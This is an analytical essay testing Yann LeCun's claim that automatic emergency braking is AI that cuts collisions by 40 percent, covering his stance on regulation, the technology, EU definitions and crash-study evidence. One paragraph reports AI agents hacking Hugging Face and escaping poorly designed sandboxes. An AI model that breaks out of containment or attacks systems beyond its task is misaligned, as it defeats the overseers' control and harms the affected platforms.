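# Yann LeCun's claim that AI already saves lives through automatic emergency braking

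## What LeCun said and what he uses the example for

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a system that brakes a car when it detects an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted enough. The computer scientist Yann LeCun cites it as evidence that artificial intelligence already saves lives. LeCun helped to invent convolutional neural networks, a type of neural network that learns from examples to recognise images. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He was chief AI scientist at Meta until 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded.

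In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) describes LeCun as the only one of the three laureates who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI. LeCun has argued publicly for several years that those risks are overblown and that much proposed regulation would do more harm than good. He used the braking example, with its 40 percent figure, in two of his statements from 2026.

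### The two statements

The longer version comes from the Winter/Spring 2026 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, the Google executive James Manyika asks LeCun what has surprised him about the last decade of AI. LeCun talks about how quickly the technology spread. He says that within eighteen months of the first papers on deep learning for speech recognition, basically every speech recogniser on a phone used a neural network. Convolutional networks, which he helped to invent, spread just as fast after 2013, he says, and within a few years cars had automatic emergency braking, "all using convolutional neural networks". He says the systems then became mandatory in Europe, "leading to a 40 percent reduction in frontal collisions", and gives a reference for the figure. He adds, "This technology was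 saving lives, and it made me proud."

LeCun (2026) posted the shorter version on X on 23 April, in reply to two other users. He begins, "Actually, AI already saves lives," and then lists examples. In several countries, AI and radiologists both examine mammograms, which improves reliability. Every car sold in the EU must have AEB: "That's AI. They reduce frontal collisions by 40%." AI makes MRI scans at least four times faster, so a full-body scan takes 40 minutes and costs about $1000, and cheaper scans let doctors find more disease, earlier. He also cites the medical progress that AI has made possible, including the prediction of protein structures, which won a Nobel Prize.

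Braking matters more to LeCun's argument than its two lines in the list suggest, because the 40 percent is the post's only figure for a harm that AI prevents. He mentions better reliability for mammograms but gives no number. His numbers for MRI are about time and price, so any lives saved there have to be inferred. He also seems to expect an objection to the braking example, because it is the only item where he adds "That's AI".

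The two wordings differ in scope. In *Daedalus* the fall in collisions follows from the European mandate, which sounds like a statement about all traffic in Europe. In the post the systems themselves reduce collisions, which sounds like a statement about the cars that have them. Suppose one car in five has AEB, and AEB prevents 40 percent of the frontal collisions those cars would otherwise have. If the cars are otherwise alike, the total falls by a fifth of 40 percent, or 8 percent. For the total to fall by 40 percent, every car on the road would need AEB, and a rule for new cars takes many years to achieve that. The post's wording is therefore more defensible. Even so, LeCun does not say which cars he is comparing or how serious the collisions are, and "frontal collisions", read literally, covers any crash at the front of a car, including head-on crashes.

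In some of his earlier speeches, LeCun argued for AI's benefits without mentioning brakes. At the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), on 19 December, he spoke of faster progress in science and medicine, wider access to information and higher productivity. A month later, at the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* session in Davos, he compared large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to driving assistance, saying they are useful if a person checks the output. In 2023 he had used cars as evidence of how limited AI still was, pointing out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours and that nobody had yet built a car that could drive itself everywhere.

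### Products and research

LeCun has objected to AI regulation since at least spring 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a conversation with DeepLearning.AI founder Andrew Ng, he said that delaying research struck him as "a new wave of obscurantism". He was "all for regulating products that get in the hands of people", but saw no point in regulating research and development because he thought this would only reduce the knowledge needed to make technology better and safer.

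LeCun's position allows more regulation than his reputation might suggest. He said governments should step in when products offered to the public endanger safety, as they do with drugs, aeroplanes and cars. He counted GPT-4 as a product because OpenAI had turned from open research to commercial development and no longer disclosed how its models worked. When an audience member asked what would make a pause a good idea, LeCun said that if a small-scale trial of a product reveals real rather than imagined harm, the developer should stop deploying it, but that this would be no reason to ban AI research. He compared this to the history of cars, which at first "didn't have good brakes" and had no safety belts. They gradually improved, and eventually a regulatory agency made sure they were safe.

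He said something similar to the BBC in June 2023, shortly before a vote on the EU's AI Act, the first broad law on artificial intelligence. According to the BBC's report, which 21st Century Chronicle reprinted, LeCun was not against regulation but thought each application needed its own rules, such as one set for AI in cars and another for AI that scans medical images. Here he does connect AI in cars with regulation, and he favours rules for it. European start-ups had told him they found the AI Act too broad and perhaps too restrictive, but he said he was no expert on the legislation.

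By May 2024, when the EU gave the Act its final approval, his complaint was more specific. In an interview with CNN in Paris, excerpted by OODA Loop, he objected that the law contained clauses regulating research and development: "I don't think it's a good idea."

Much of his worry concerns open-source models, which anyone may download and adapt. He argues that if rules make it too risky to publish such models, a handful of companies will control the technology and, through it, much of what people read and learn. In an X post covered in The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward*, he called this the most dangerous outcome imaginable. He also suspects that some of the people asking for regulation want this outcome. In an October 2023 interview with the *Financial Times*, quoted in Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us*, he accused them of seeking "regulatory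 capture under the guise of AI safety". Regulatory capture means that regulated firms shape the rules for their own benefit.

At the Security Council he asked governments to unify their rules to avoid hindering open-source models, though he also said these models must be rigorously tested. In Davos he said that people in government had been "brainwashed to some extent" into believing in existential risk, and that the resulting rules were counterproductive because they made it essentially illegal to distribute open-source AI. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes another speech at the UN, from June 2026, in which he likened limits on access to AI to limits on the printing press in the 15th century and called them "akin to medieval obscurantism".

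LeCun's then employer, Meta, had a stake in this because it gave away its Llama models and stood to lose from restrictions on open release. TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* pointed out the irony of a Meta executive warning against control by a few companies on the West Coast of the United States. LeCun has held the same position since leaving Meta, so his old job probably does not explain much of it.

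In his June 2026 speech, LeCun told his audience that he was talking about AI built around large language models, and not necessarily about "specialized application of AI". Emergency braking is a specialised application with one job, as are the systems that read mammograms or speed up MRI scans. So the benefits he listed in April come from narrow systems, while the rules he opposes are mostly for general ones.

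### The jet comparison

The jet engine is LeCun's favourite illustration of his claim that safety rules for advanced AI are premature. In the conversation with Ng, he asked how anyone could design safe jet engines before inventing the aeroplane, or seatbelts for a car that does not exist. He told the BBC that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. He used the same date with Griffiths (2023), in an interview recorded before the Munk Debate on whether AI poses an existential threat, and called AI safety "just another engineering problem". When he made the comparison to CNN in 2024, he gave the year as 1925.

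LeCun argues that nobody can make a machine safe without knowing its design, and that nobody yet has the design of a human-level AI. Engineers made jets extremely reliable once they had jets to work on, and he expects the same of AI. He told Griffiths that if people cannot build it safely, they will not build it, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars in the last century. In the *Financial Times* interview, he said that regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them.

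As an argument about timing, this has some force, at least against rules that try to specify safety features for machines nobody knows how to build, but much less against rules for systems already in use. Gizmodo objected that LeCun was ignoring the harms of existing AI, including bias in image generators, language models and autonomous vehicles. His own examples also count against extending the argument beyond timing. He told Griffiths that making turbojets safe took an enormous amount of resources, and his history of the car ends with a regulator. The comparison might justify waiting for a technology to exist before writing rules for it, but it gives no reason to leave existing technology such as AEB without rules.

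LeCun had earlier used jets to argue that it was too early to work on the safety of advanced AI. He used them differently at a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, where he rejected calls to slow down AI development that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had supported. According to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said that developing AI is safer than building jets, as long as it follows suitable safety standards. He now assumed that developers could have such standards, and argued that with them the danger was small. He also said that AI advances gradually, field by field, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear.

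Eleven days earlier, *Fortune* had published Forlini's interview with LeCun. By then there had been a series of incidents with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about these incidents and called them "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He was angry instead at Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose warnings that AI could kill everyone he called "incredibly destructive for everybody".

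This fits what LeCun told Ng's audience in 2023, that when a product causes harm, the product should be corrected. But he also told Forlini that many AI labs do not understand security. If that is true of the companies building the agents, it is hard to see why they should be left to make the corrections on their own.

### From brakes to rules

In *Daedalus*, LeCun uses the braking example to illustrate how quickly industry takes up a technology that works. When Manyika later asks him about safety and geopolitical arguments against open science, LeCun answers that secrecy slows research down and does not return to cars. In the April post, he uses the example to answer people who doubt that AI does any good, and he mentions the European requirement with apparent approval. He does not use braking to argue against regulation in either statement, and his examples when he argues against regulating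 research are jets and the printing press.

It is still easy to see how the two lines of thought join up. LeCun told Ng that governments must be "very careful if you regulate technology that people want" and that helps them, and his cautionary tale was the Ottoman Empire, which by his account stopped the printing press and became an intellectual backwater. If AI already prevents deaths on the road, then rules that hold AI back may cost lives. Put together in this way, the argument has four premises, of which the first three come from the statements of 2026 and the fourth from his wider case against regulation:

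1. Automatic emergency braking is AI.
2. It cuts collisions by 40 percent.
3. It therefore saves lives.
4. Restrictive rules on AI would put such benefits at risk.

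## How automatic emergency braking works and whether it is AI

The first premise, that AEB is AI, depends on what happens between the sensor and the brakes. According to Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, the process usually starts when sensors detect an obstacle in the car's path. Many cars then give a forward collision warning, which only alerts the driver. If the driver does not react in time, the car brakes by itself. The driver can override the braking, for example by turning the steering wheel. Heavy rain, snow, fog, strong sunlight, darkness and bends can keep the system from working.

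### From sensor to brakes

Carmakers use radar, lasers and cameras, alone or together, to detect obstacles. Radar measures the distance to an object and how fast the gap is closing. A laser sensor, or lidar, measures distance by timing how long a pulse of light takes to bounce back, and repeated measurements give the closing speed. A camera is cheap and captures far more detail, but software has to work out what objects are in the image and how far away they are.

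A radar or lidar system may need only a strong enough echo from the right place to register an obstacle. Detecting a pedestrian in a camera image is harder, because the pattern of pixels changes with clothing, posture and light. It is very difficult to write rules by hand that pick out every pedestrian and nothing else, so engineers train software on large numbers of labelled images. Today that software is usually a convolutional neural network.

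The system next estimates the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a stopped car 15 m ahead. The time to collision is 15 / 10, or 1.5 seconds. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. If the car brakes at 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity, it needs 100 / 10, or 10 m, to stop. That leaves 5 m, which the car covers in half a second at its current speed, so it will stop in time if it starts braking before then.

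A driver who needs a second to react travels 10 m before touching the brake pedal. That leaves 5 m, but stopping takes 6.25 m under hard braking at 8 m/s². The car hits the stopped car at about 16 km/h. This is still much better than hitting it at 36 km/h, because the moving car has only a fifth of the energy it had at that speed.

A warning at 15 m would come too late for this driver. If he took one second to react and then braked at 5 m/s², he would need the warning at least 20 m away, when the time to collision was 2 seconds. *Implementing an Autonomous Emergency Braking with Simulink using two Radar Sensors* (2019) describes a simulated system that warns the driver when the time to collision falls below a threshold. Its calculations include the driver's reaction time and the car's stopping time. If the driver does nothing, the system brakes partially, in stages, and then fully. Designers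 have to compromise on such thresholds, because braking earlier can prevent more crashes but also cause more false activations, in which the car brakes for no reason.

Once the system has a distance and a speed, the remaining steps need only arithmetic and fixed thresholds, though engineers could use learning there too. Amnon Shashua co-founded Mobileye, which supplies carmakers with cameras and chips for driver assistance. In *Computer vision, wearable computing and the future of transportation*, his slides for a 2015 summer course, he suggested that neural networks could also combine data from several sensors and make control decisions. But learning has the clearest advantage over rules in recognising objects in images.

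A camera can help trigger automatic braking without machine learning if its task is simple enough. *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in which radar finds the obstacle and the camera only confirms that something is there. The software takes the small patch of the image where the radar has located an object and counts the pixels that lie on an edge, meaning a sharp change in brightness. If these pixels make up at least 2.5 percent of the patch, the software accepts the object as real. It then brakes if the object is between 3 and 25 m away and the time to collision, minus a one-second allowance, is below 2.5 seconds. People chose all these numbers, and the system needed no training data.

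They tested it on a golf cart, mostly at 20 to 30 km/h. The cart braked in all 33 staged emergencies, some involving pedestrians and bicycles. It also braked in all three tests in which the object stood safely outside its path. Three tests are too few for a reliable rate, but a car that braked this way in traffic would be unsellable. A neural network might not have fixed this, because the published braking rule does not check whether the object is in the way. In the evening, only 27 percent of the patches that the camera check accepted contained an obstacle, because street lights and reflections also produced edges.

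### What counts as an AI system

Most of the definition in the EU's AI Act fits any AEB system. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, has explicit or implicit objectives, and produces outputs such as predictions or decisions that can influence its surroundings. It may adapt after deployment but does not have to. AEB acts without the driver, aims to avoid or soften a crash, and influences its surroundings by braking. The definition also requires that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and it is doubtful whether every AEB system does this.

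According to the Act's preamble, this excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that the requirement mainly concerns how developers build a system. Under the guidelines, software that learned to classify images from labelled examples, such as images labelled as cars, qualifies, but software that follows fixed, human-programmed rules at every stage does not. The guidelines also exclude classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates positions without having learned from data.

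On this reading, a camera system with a trained network is AI, but a laser or radar system that brakes when a calculated number passes a threshold most likely is not.

Someone defending LeCun could reply that the Commission also accepts systems that reason from knowledge encoded by human experts, such as early programs for medical diagnosis. A braking controller contains its engineers' knowledge too. The comparison seems a stretch for a controller that only compares one number with another, since the diagnostic programs drew conclusions from many facts and rules. But the boundary is unclear, because the Commission lists search as an AI technique yet excludes the chess program, which works by search. It also says that nobody can draw up a complete list and that each system needs its own assessment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition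 means. Meeting the definition does not by itself create any obligations.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition of an AI system is very close to the EU's, runs an online monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *Automatic Emergency Braking AI Significantly Reduces Vehicle Crashes*, gives LeCun some support by labelling AEB "an AI system". But it is weak evidence for anything beyond common usage, because an AI generated the text and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view. The entry also applies the label to AEB in general, whatever the sensors or software.

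Common usage favours LeCun. If AI means any machine that senses its surroundings and acts towards a goal, all AEB is AI, but that definition also covers thermostats. His claim also holds up fairly well under the narrower EU definition, because he was writing in April 2026 about cars now on sale. Akula and colleagues, who would like to see simpler systems, report that in most designs combining radar and camera, the camera detects objects by deep learning. "That's AI" is therefore probably right for most new cars because of how they recognise objects, though the braking itself may still follow fixed rules.

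### The first systems used lasers

In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun makes the stronger claim that the AEB systems of the years after 2013 all used convolutional networks. His date for the networks is about right. Shashua's slides show that a convolutional network won the main image recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. In May 2014, *Convolutional Networks* (LeCun, 2014) listed Facebook, Google and Microsoft among the companies that had widely deployed such networks in the previous two years.

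But cars had AEB before that. Volvo made City Safety, a low-speed system, standard on its XC60 from the 2010 model year. *City Safety*, a 2009 paper by Volvo engineers Distner, Bengtsson and colleagues, describes how it worked. An infrared laser at the top of the windscreen measured the distance to the vehicle ahead. Fifty times a second, the system calculated how sharply the car would have to brake to avoid a collision. When that figure passed a first threshold and the driver had not responded, the system prepared the brakes. When it passed a higher threshold, the car braked at about 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity.

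City Safety worked only up to 30 km/h and gave no warning. The engineers made it brake late and harshly so that drivers would not rely on it. It could prevent a collision if the difference in speed was below 15 km/h, and above that it could only soften the impact. At 15 km/h, a car braking at 0.5 g stops in less than 2 m, so the sensor needed little range. The engineers put the range at 10 m, while Volvo's *New Technology for Avoiding Low-Speed Collisions*, a US press release, gave it as 18 feet, or about 5.5 m.

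Distner and colleagues describe a system that uses a laser, a calculation and two thresholds, and they mention no neural network or training on data. They say they developed the system around a "recognition pattern", the rear end of another vehicle, but don't explain how the software matched it. They collected data from a million kilometres of driving and used it to check for false activations.

*Effectiveness of Volvo's City Safety low-speed autonomous emergency braking system* (Cicchino, 2016), an early US study, compared these cars (XC60s from model years 2010 to 2012 and S60s from 2011 and 2012) with similar cars that lacked the system. It found that the Volvos had 41 percent fewer crashes in which they ran into the back of another vehicle. The S60 had the same laser unit as the XC60, according to a Volvo service manual reposted by Operation CHARM, a free archive of repair manuals. So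 a reduction almost identical to LeCun's 40 percent came from cars whose standard braking system had no neural network, as far as its engineers described it.

Some of the cars in the study may have had a second system besides the laser. In The Engineer's *Volvo's eye on the road*, Distner explains that buyers could add Collision Warning with Full Auto Brake, which worked from 4 mph up to full speed. Shashua's slides date the first AEB for pedestrians to 2010–11 and use the S60, launched in May 2010, as an example of emergency braking. If some of the cars had a camera system of this kind, it may well have learned from examples, since engineers were already training simpler software to find pedestrians. But it is unlikely to have used a convolutional network, because it came out two years before the 2012 contest.

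Other carmakers besides Volvo used lasers. Ford's Active City Stop used lidar and worked at up to 30 km/h, according to an award assessment by Euro NCAP (2011), the European crash-testing programme. Mazda's low-speed system from the same period is also generally described as laser-based.

### When neural networks arrived

LeCun's claim fits the later camera systems better. According to Shashua's timeline, Mobileye's first camera-only AEB came out in 2013 and could brake only partially. A version with full braking followed in 2015. In his slides from that year, Shashua presented deep networks as the way to make the next major advance in driver assistance. They can handle many types of object, use the context of a whole scene, and label things that do not fit neatly into a box, such as guard rails. He also listed their drawbacks for cars, including that they were large, needed huge training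 sets and had not been designed to run in real time.

By then the networks were already moving into products. Eyes of Things' *The Future of Computer Vision and Automated Driving by Prof. Amnon Shashua*, a set of notes on one of Shashua's talks, records that Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip ran convolutional networks to label pixels, plan paths and recognise general objects and traffic signs. The chip entered mass production in early 2015. That November, Mobileye (2015) told investors it had recently released two functions, one that finds the free space on the road and one that predicts the path ahead. Shashua's slides list both under deep networks.

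This fits LeCun's "within a few years", but it is less clear that the networks were used for emergency braking then. Shashua's slides list braking under vehicle and pedestrian detection, which Mobileye had sold for years, and put free space and path planning under autonomous driving. One new use of deep networks was detecting vehicles from any angle, which could have helped with braking, but the slides do not connect the two.

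Whatever the exact date, Mobileye's choice affected a large part of the market. The company shipped 2.7 million chips in 2014, and 18 carmakers had its technology in 160 models. *The Evolution of EyeQ*, a later Mobileye product page, says the company has more than 27 manufacturers as customers and designs its chips for tasks that include deep neural networks.

The number of crashes that the networks themselves prevent is harder to find out. Mobileye's *Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) cites a US finding of 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes, but that figure combines all vehicle types and model years, so it does not separate cars with neural networks from cars without them. To measure this, researchers would have to compare cars that differed only in their recognition software, which is difficult because carmakers tend to upgrade sensors, speed range and braking force at the same time.

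The networks probably matter most for pedestrian AEB, where the system has to recognise a person. Distner and colleagues wrote that City Safety might detect a pedestrian but that they had developed it for the backs of cars. A laser and a threshold already worked well for low-speed rear-end crashes.

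## What crash studies show about the 40 percent figure and lives saved

### The study LeCun cites

In *Daedalus*, LeCun's source for the 40 percent figure is *Effectiveness of low speed autonomous emergency braking in real-world rear-end crashes* (2015), by Fildes, Keall and colleagues. They found that cars with low-speed AEB, such as Volvo's City Safety, hit the back of another vehicle 38 percent less often than similar cars without it. The paper came out years before the EU required AEB in cars, so it cannot show that the mandate had any effect.

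AEB was still rare at the time, and no single country had enough crashes to study, so researchers in six countries analysed their own police records from 2009 onwards in an agreed format and pooled the results in a meta-analysis. The countries were Australia and five in Europe, according to RoadSafe, a road safety organisation. Most of the cars with AEB were Volvo XC60s.

The researchers did not know how far each group of cars had travelled, so they used a method called induced exposure. It uses crashes that the technology should not affect to estimate how much a group of cars is on the road. In this case, those were crashes where another car hit them from behind. In one country, cars with AEB hit another car from behind 21 times and were hit from behind 84 times, a ratio of 0.25. For comparable cars without AEB, the numbers were 202 and 435, a ratio of 0.46. The ratio was 46 percent lower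 for cars with AEB, so AEB appeared to prevent 46 percent of the crashes in which a car hits another from behind.

The average across the six countries, weighted toward the more precise results, was 38 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 18 to 53 percent. It is this wide because the cars with AEB had hit other cars only 88 times in all six countries. The researchers counted only two-car crashes in which someone was injured, which their abstract does not mention.

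Induced exposure could make AEB look more effective than it is. If cars that brake hard by themselves get hit from behind more often, the ratio falls even if they hit just as many cars as before. Fildes and colleagues acknowledged this. They also could not adjust for drivers' age and sex or the type of car. Leaving out similar adjustments had raised the estimate by 30 percent in an earlier study of electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, but they did not know whether the same was true of AEB.

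### Larger studies from the United States

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, reached a very similar figure a year later. *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) used police reports from 22 states to compare cars that had optional AEB with cars of the same models that did not. Those with AEB had 39 percent fewer rear-end crashes. After adding another carmaker and another year of data from some states, IIHS put the reduction at 50 percent for all rear-end crashes and 56 percent for those with injuries.

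Nearly all the cars with optional AEB also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and may have prevented some of the crashes. It probably does not explain most of the effect, because drivers have to switch it on each time. The reduction was also 41 percent for Volvos with standard City Safety, most of which did not have adaptive cruise control.

In *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking*, Cicchino (2018) found 43 percent fewer rear-end crashes per insured vehicle year, with a confidence interval of 25 to 57 percent, after adjusting for the driver's age, sex, marital status and insurance risk. She warned that the estimate could be too high or too low because people who pay extra for a safety system may drive differently from those who don't. She also cites a Swedish study of insurance claims in which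 low-speed AEB on Volvos reduced rear-end crashes by only 27 percent.

The largest study so far comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) matched nine carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 49 percent, with a confidence interval of 48 to 50 percent. The reduction was 46 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 percent for model years 2021 to 2023.

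PARTS also used induced exposure, but had enough data to adjust for the driver, the weather, the road and the age of the model. Cars with AEB hit another vehicle from behind 115,248 times and were hit 364,432 times, compared with 467,649 and 618,350 for cars without it. The same formula as before gives a 58 percent reduction from these raw counts, nine points more than the adjusted result. The lack of these adjustments in Fildes and colleagues' study could therefore have affected its estimate.

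The worry that cars with AEB get hit from behind more often looks less serious after a separate analysis that NHTSA reports on its *PARTS* page. That analysis used the distance each vehicle had travelled instead of a comparison group of crashes, and it estimated a 50 percent reduction, compared with 48 percent using the usual method.

The narrow confidence interval accounts only for random error. PARTS knew which cars were built with AEB, but not whether the driver had switched it off. Every car with AEB also had forward collision warning, so the 49 percent reduction is the combined effect of the warning and the braking. In the revised IIHS results, warnings alone reduced rear-end crashes by 27 percent. If that is right, of every 100 crashes, 73 would still happen with a warning alone and about 50 with a warning and automatic braking, so the braking prevents about a third of the crashes that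 the warning does not.

PARTS found AEB less effective in the dark, in bad weather, on bends, with older drivers and in full-size pickup trucks. In *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), PARTS examined which rear-end crashes still involve cars with AEB, and found these cars overrepresented on wintry roads, on bends and among older drivers. That study did not measure effectiveness, but its results suggest similar weaknesses.

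### From rear-end crashes to all crashes

So LeCun's 40 percent is a fair figure for rear-end crashes, and probably too low for recent cars. It is harder to defend for frontal collisions in general, because none of these studies measured AEB's effect on head-on crashes or crashes into trees, and the results for pedestrians are much weaker.

Even among rear-end crashes, the effect depends on what the car is about to hit. In *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023), IIHS reported 53 percent fewer crashes into the back of other passenger vehicles, but only 38 percent fewer into medium or heavy trucks and 41 percent fewer into motorcycles. IIHS researchers suggested that motorcycles are hard for cameras and radar to detect because they are narrow, and that the software has trouble with the dimensions of very large vehicles.

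PARTS found that pedestrian AEB reduced pedestrian crashes by 9 percent, with a confidence interval of 3 to 14 percent. In 2022, IIHS had estimated the reduction at 27 percent, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims*. The gap may be partly because PARTS also counted cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom some systems cannot detect. IIHS found that the technology worked less well at night. Tests by the motoring organisation AAA showed an improvement by 2025, though performance in the dark still varied widely between models.

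IIHS calculated that if all vehicles had had AEB in 2013, there would have been at least 700,000 fewer rear-end crashes. That was about 40 percent of rear-end crashes but only 13 percent of all crashes reported to the police, because rear-end crashes make up about a third of the total. With the revised estimate of a 50 percent reduction in rear-end crashes, AEB would prevent about 17 percent of all reported crashes. Both the 13 and 17 percent figures assume AEB in every vehicle on the road.

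Insurance claims show similar results. For *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), an affiliate of IIHS compared Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023 with different sets of driver assistance. Cars with AEB alone had 13 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 9 percent fewer for injuries to other people. These figures cover claims of every kind, including the many from car parks, where front AEB doesn't help a driver who is reversing. The 13 percent figure matches the one for 2013 by coincidence, since this one is based on claims against a single make of car and the other on police reports.

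| Source | Crashes or claims counted | Reduction with AEB |
|---|---|---|
| Fildes and colleagues, 2015 | Two-car rear-end crashes with injuries, low-speed AEB | 38% |
| IIHS, 2016, revised | Rear-end crashes | 50% |
| Cicchino, 2018 | Rear-end crashes, General Motors cars | 43% |
| PARTS, 2025 | Rear-end crashes | 49% |
| PARTS, 2025 | Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users | 9% |
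| IIHS, 2026 | Property damage claims of all kinds, Mazda cars | 13% |

### How many lives

The paper LeCun cites does not measure deaths. In it, Fildes and colleagues wrote that earlier studies suggested the technology could markedly reduce fatal and serious injuries, but most of those studies were simulations or reviews of case files. In one of them, from 2011, German insurers forecast reductions of 35.7 percent in slight injuries, 9.4 percent in serious injuries and 2.2 percent in deaths.

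Evidence from real crashes came a decade later. In *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), PARTS found that AEB reduced fatal or serious rear-end crashes by 42 percent (confidence interval 36 to 47 percent) and those with minor injuries by 57 percent. One likely reason for the difference is that severe crashes tend to happen at higher speeds, which give a car less time to stop. Another is that they often involve the vehicles AEB handles least well. According to IIHS, the struck vehicle is a medium or heavy truck or a motorcycle in about 43 percent of fatal rear-end crashes, while it is another passenger vehicle in 97 percent of rear-end crashes overall.

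PARTS did not separate deaths from serious injuries, but its numbers make it very likely that AEB has already saved lives. The cars with AEB had 1,064 fatal or serious rear-end crashes. If AEB reduced such crashes by 42 percent, the same cars would have had about 1,830 without it. So AEB, together with the warning, prevented some 760 such crashes or made them less severe, in 16 states over about eight years.

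Rear-end crashes are common but seldom deadly. Only about 1 percent of those in the PARTS data were fatal or serious. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) puts US deaths in rear-end crashes with semitrailers at more than 400 a year, and deaths of motorcyclists hit from behind at more than 200. If these 600 deaths are about 43 percent of the total, rear-end crashes by passenger vehicles kill roughly 1,400 people a year. That is about 4 percent of the 36,640 people who, by NHTSA's estimate, died on US roads in 2025. The true number could well be higher, since both counts are minimums and the 43 percent refers to crashes rather than deaths.

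Cutting 1,400 deaths by 42 percent would save about 600 lives a year, compared with having no AEB in any car. Preventing pedestrian deaths could save as many again or more, because pedestrians account for 18 percent of US road deaths, according to MITRE (2025), the non-profit organisation that runs PARTS. PARTS estimated that pedestrian AEB reduces fatal or serious pedestrian crashes by 10 percent, but had too few cases to rule out chance. A 10 percent cut in the more than 7,000 pedestrian deaths each year would save about another 700 lives. Using the 27 percent reduction from IIHS would give a much higher total, but that figure covers crashes of all severities, and the systems IIHS studied worked less well at night.

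On these assumptions, AEB in every American car would prevent about 1,300 deaths a year, or 3 to 4 percent of road deaths. I would not rely much on the exact number, but it is hard to get near 40 percent from any of this evidence.

NHTSA's forecast for its 2024 AEB rule is lower. It projects that the rule will save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year in rear-end and pedestrian crashes combined. The 360 lives are about 1 percent of US traffic deaths in 2025. But practically every new passenger vehicle in the US already had AEB by 2023, according to IIHS, so most of the rule's gain presumably comes from better systems rather than from fitting AEB to cars that would otherwise lack it. AEB as a whole is therefore likely to save more than 360 lives a year.

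US road deaths fell by 6.7 percent in 2025, and pedestrian deaths fell by nearly 11 percent in the first half of that year, but these figures don't show whether AEB saved lives. Axios notes that the report on pedestrian deaths mentioned AEB as a technology that can help but did not directly attribute the fall to any cause. Deaths had risen sharply during the pandemic, mostly because people drove more dangerously, so some of the decline may be a return to normal.

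### When the car brakes for no reason

AEB can also do harm through false activation. On the evening of 11 December 2021, a Tesla taxi was travelling up the Avenue d'Ivry in Paris with Autopilot, Tesla's driving assistance system, off. According to BEA-TT, the French agency that investigates land transport accidents, AEB braked the car suddenly about halfway up the street, probably without any obstacle nearby. The driver probably mistook this for regenerative braking, which slows an electric car while recharging its battery.

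The driver then pressed the accelerator, and the car hit a cyclist at 118 km/h, according to the OECD's *Tesla urged to revise emergency braking AI after fatal 2021 Paris crash*, a machine-written summary of press reports. BEA-TT reported one person killed and about twenty injured.

Tesla told the French government within days that it saw no sign of a technical fault (Rosemain and Pineau, 2021). The French energy and climate directorate, DGEC, later wrote that AEB seemed to have triggered wrongly and that the driver seemed not to have recognised it. By DGEC's account, the false activation started the chain of events, but the car reached its deadly speed because the driver kept accelerating.

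BEA-TT recommended that pressing the accelerator should no longer cancel emergency braking, a change that might have prevented the Paris crash. Tesla objected that drivers would then lose adequate control and could do nothing about the dangers of a false activation. DGEC also wanted drivers to keep the override, arguing that a safety system should not stop them from deliberately controlling the car.

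The rear-end studies would not have counted this crash, since they include only cars that run into the back of another vehicle. The Mazda study is a better check on such harm because it covers claims for injuries to other road users in all types of crash, and cars with AEB still had 9 percent fewer of these claims. It is less informative about injuries to drivers who run into the back of a car that has braked for no reason, because those drivers' own insurers usually pay.

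## What the example shows about regulating AI

The fourth premise is that restrictive rules on AI would put benefits like those of AEB at risk. A serious argument for this is that if a technology prevents injuries, delaying it means some people get hurt who otherwise wouldn't have been, and nobody can identify which accident victims they are.

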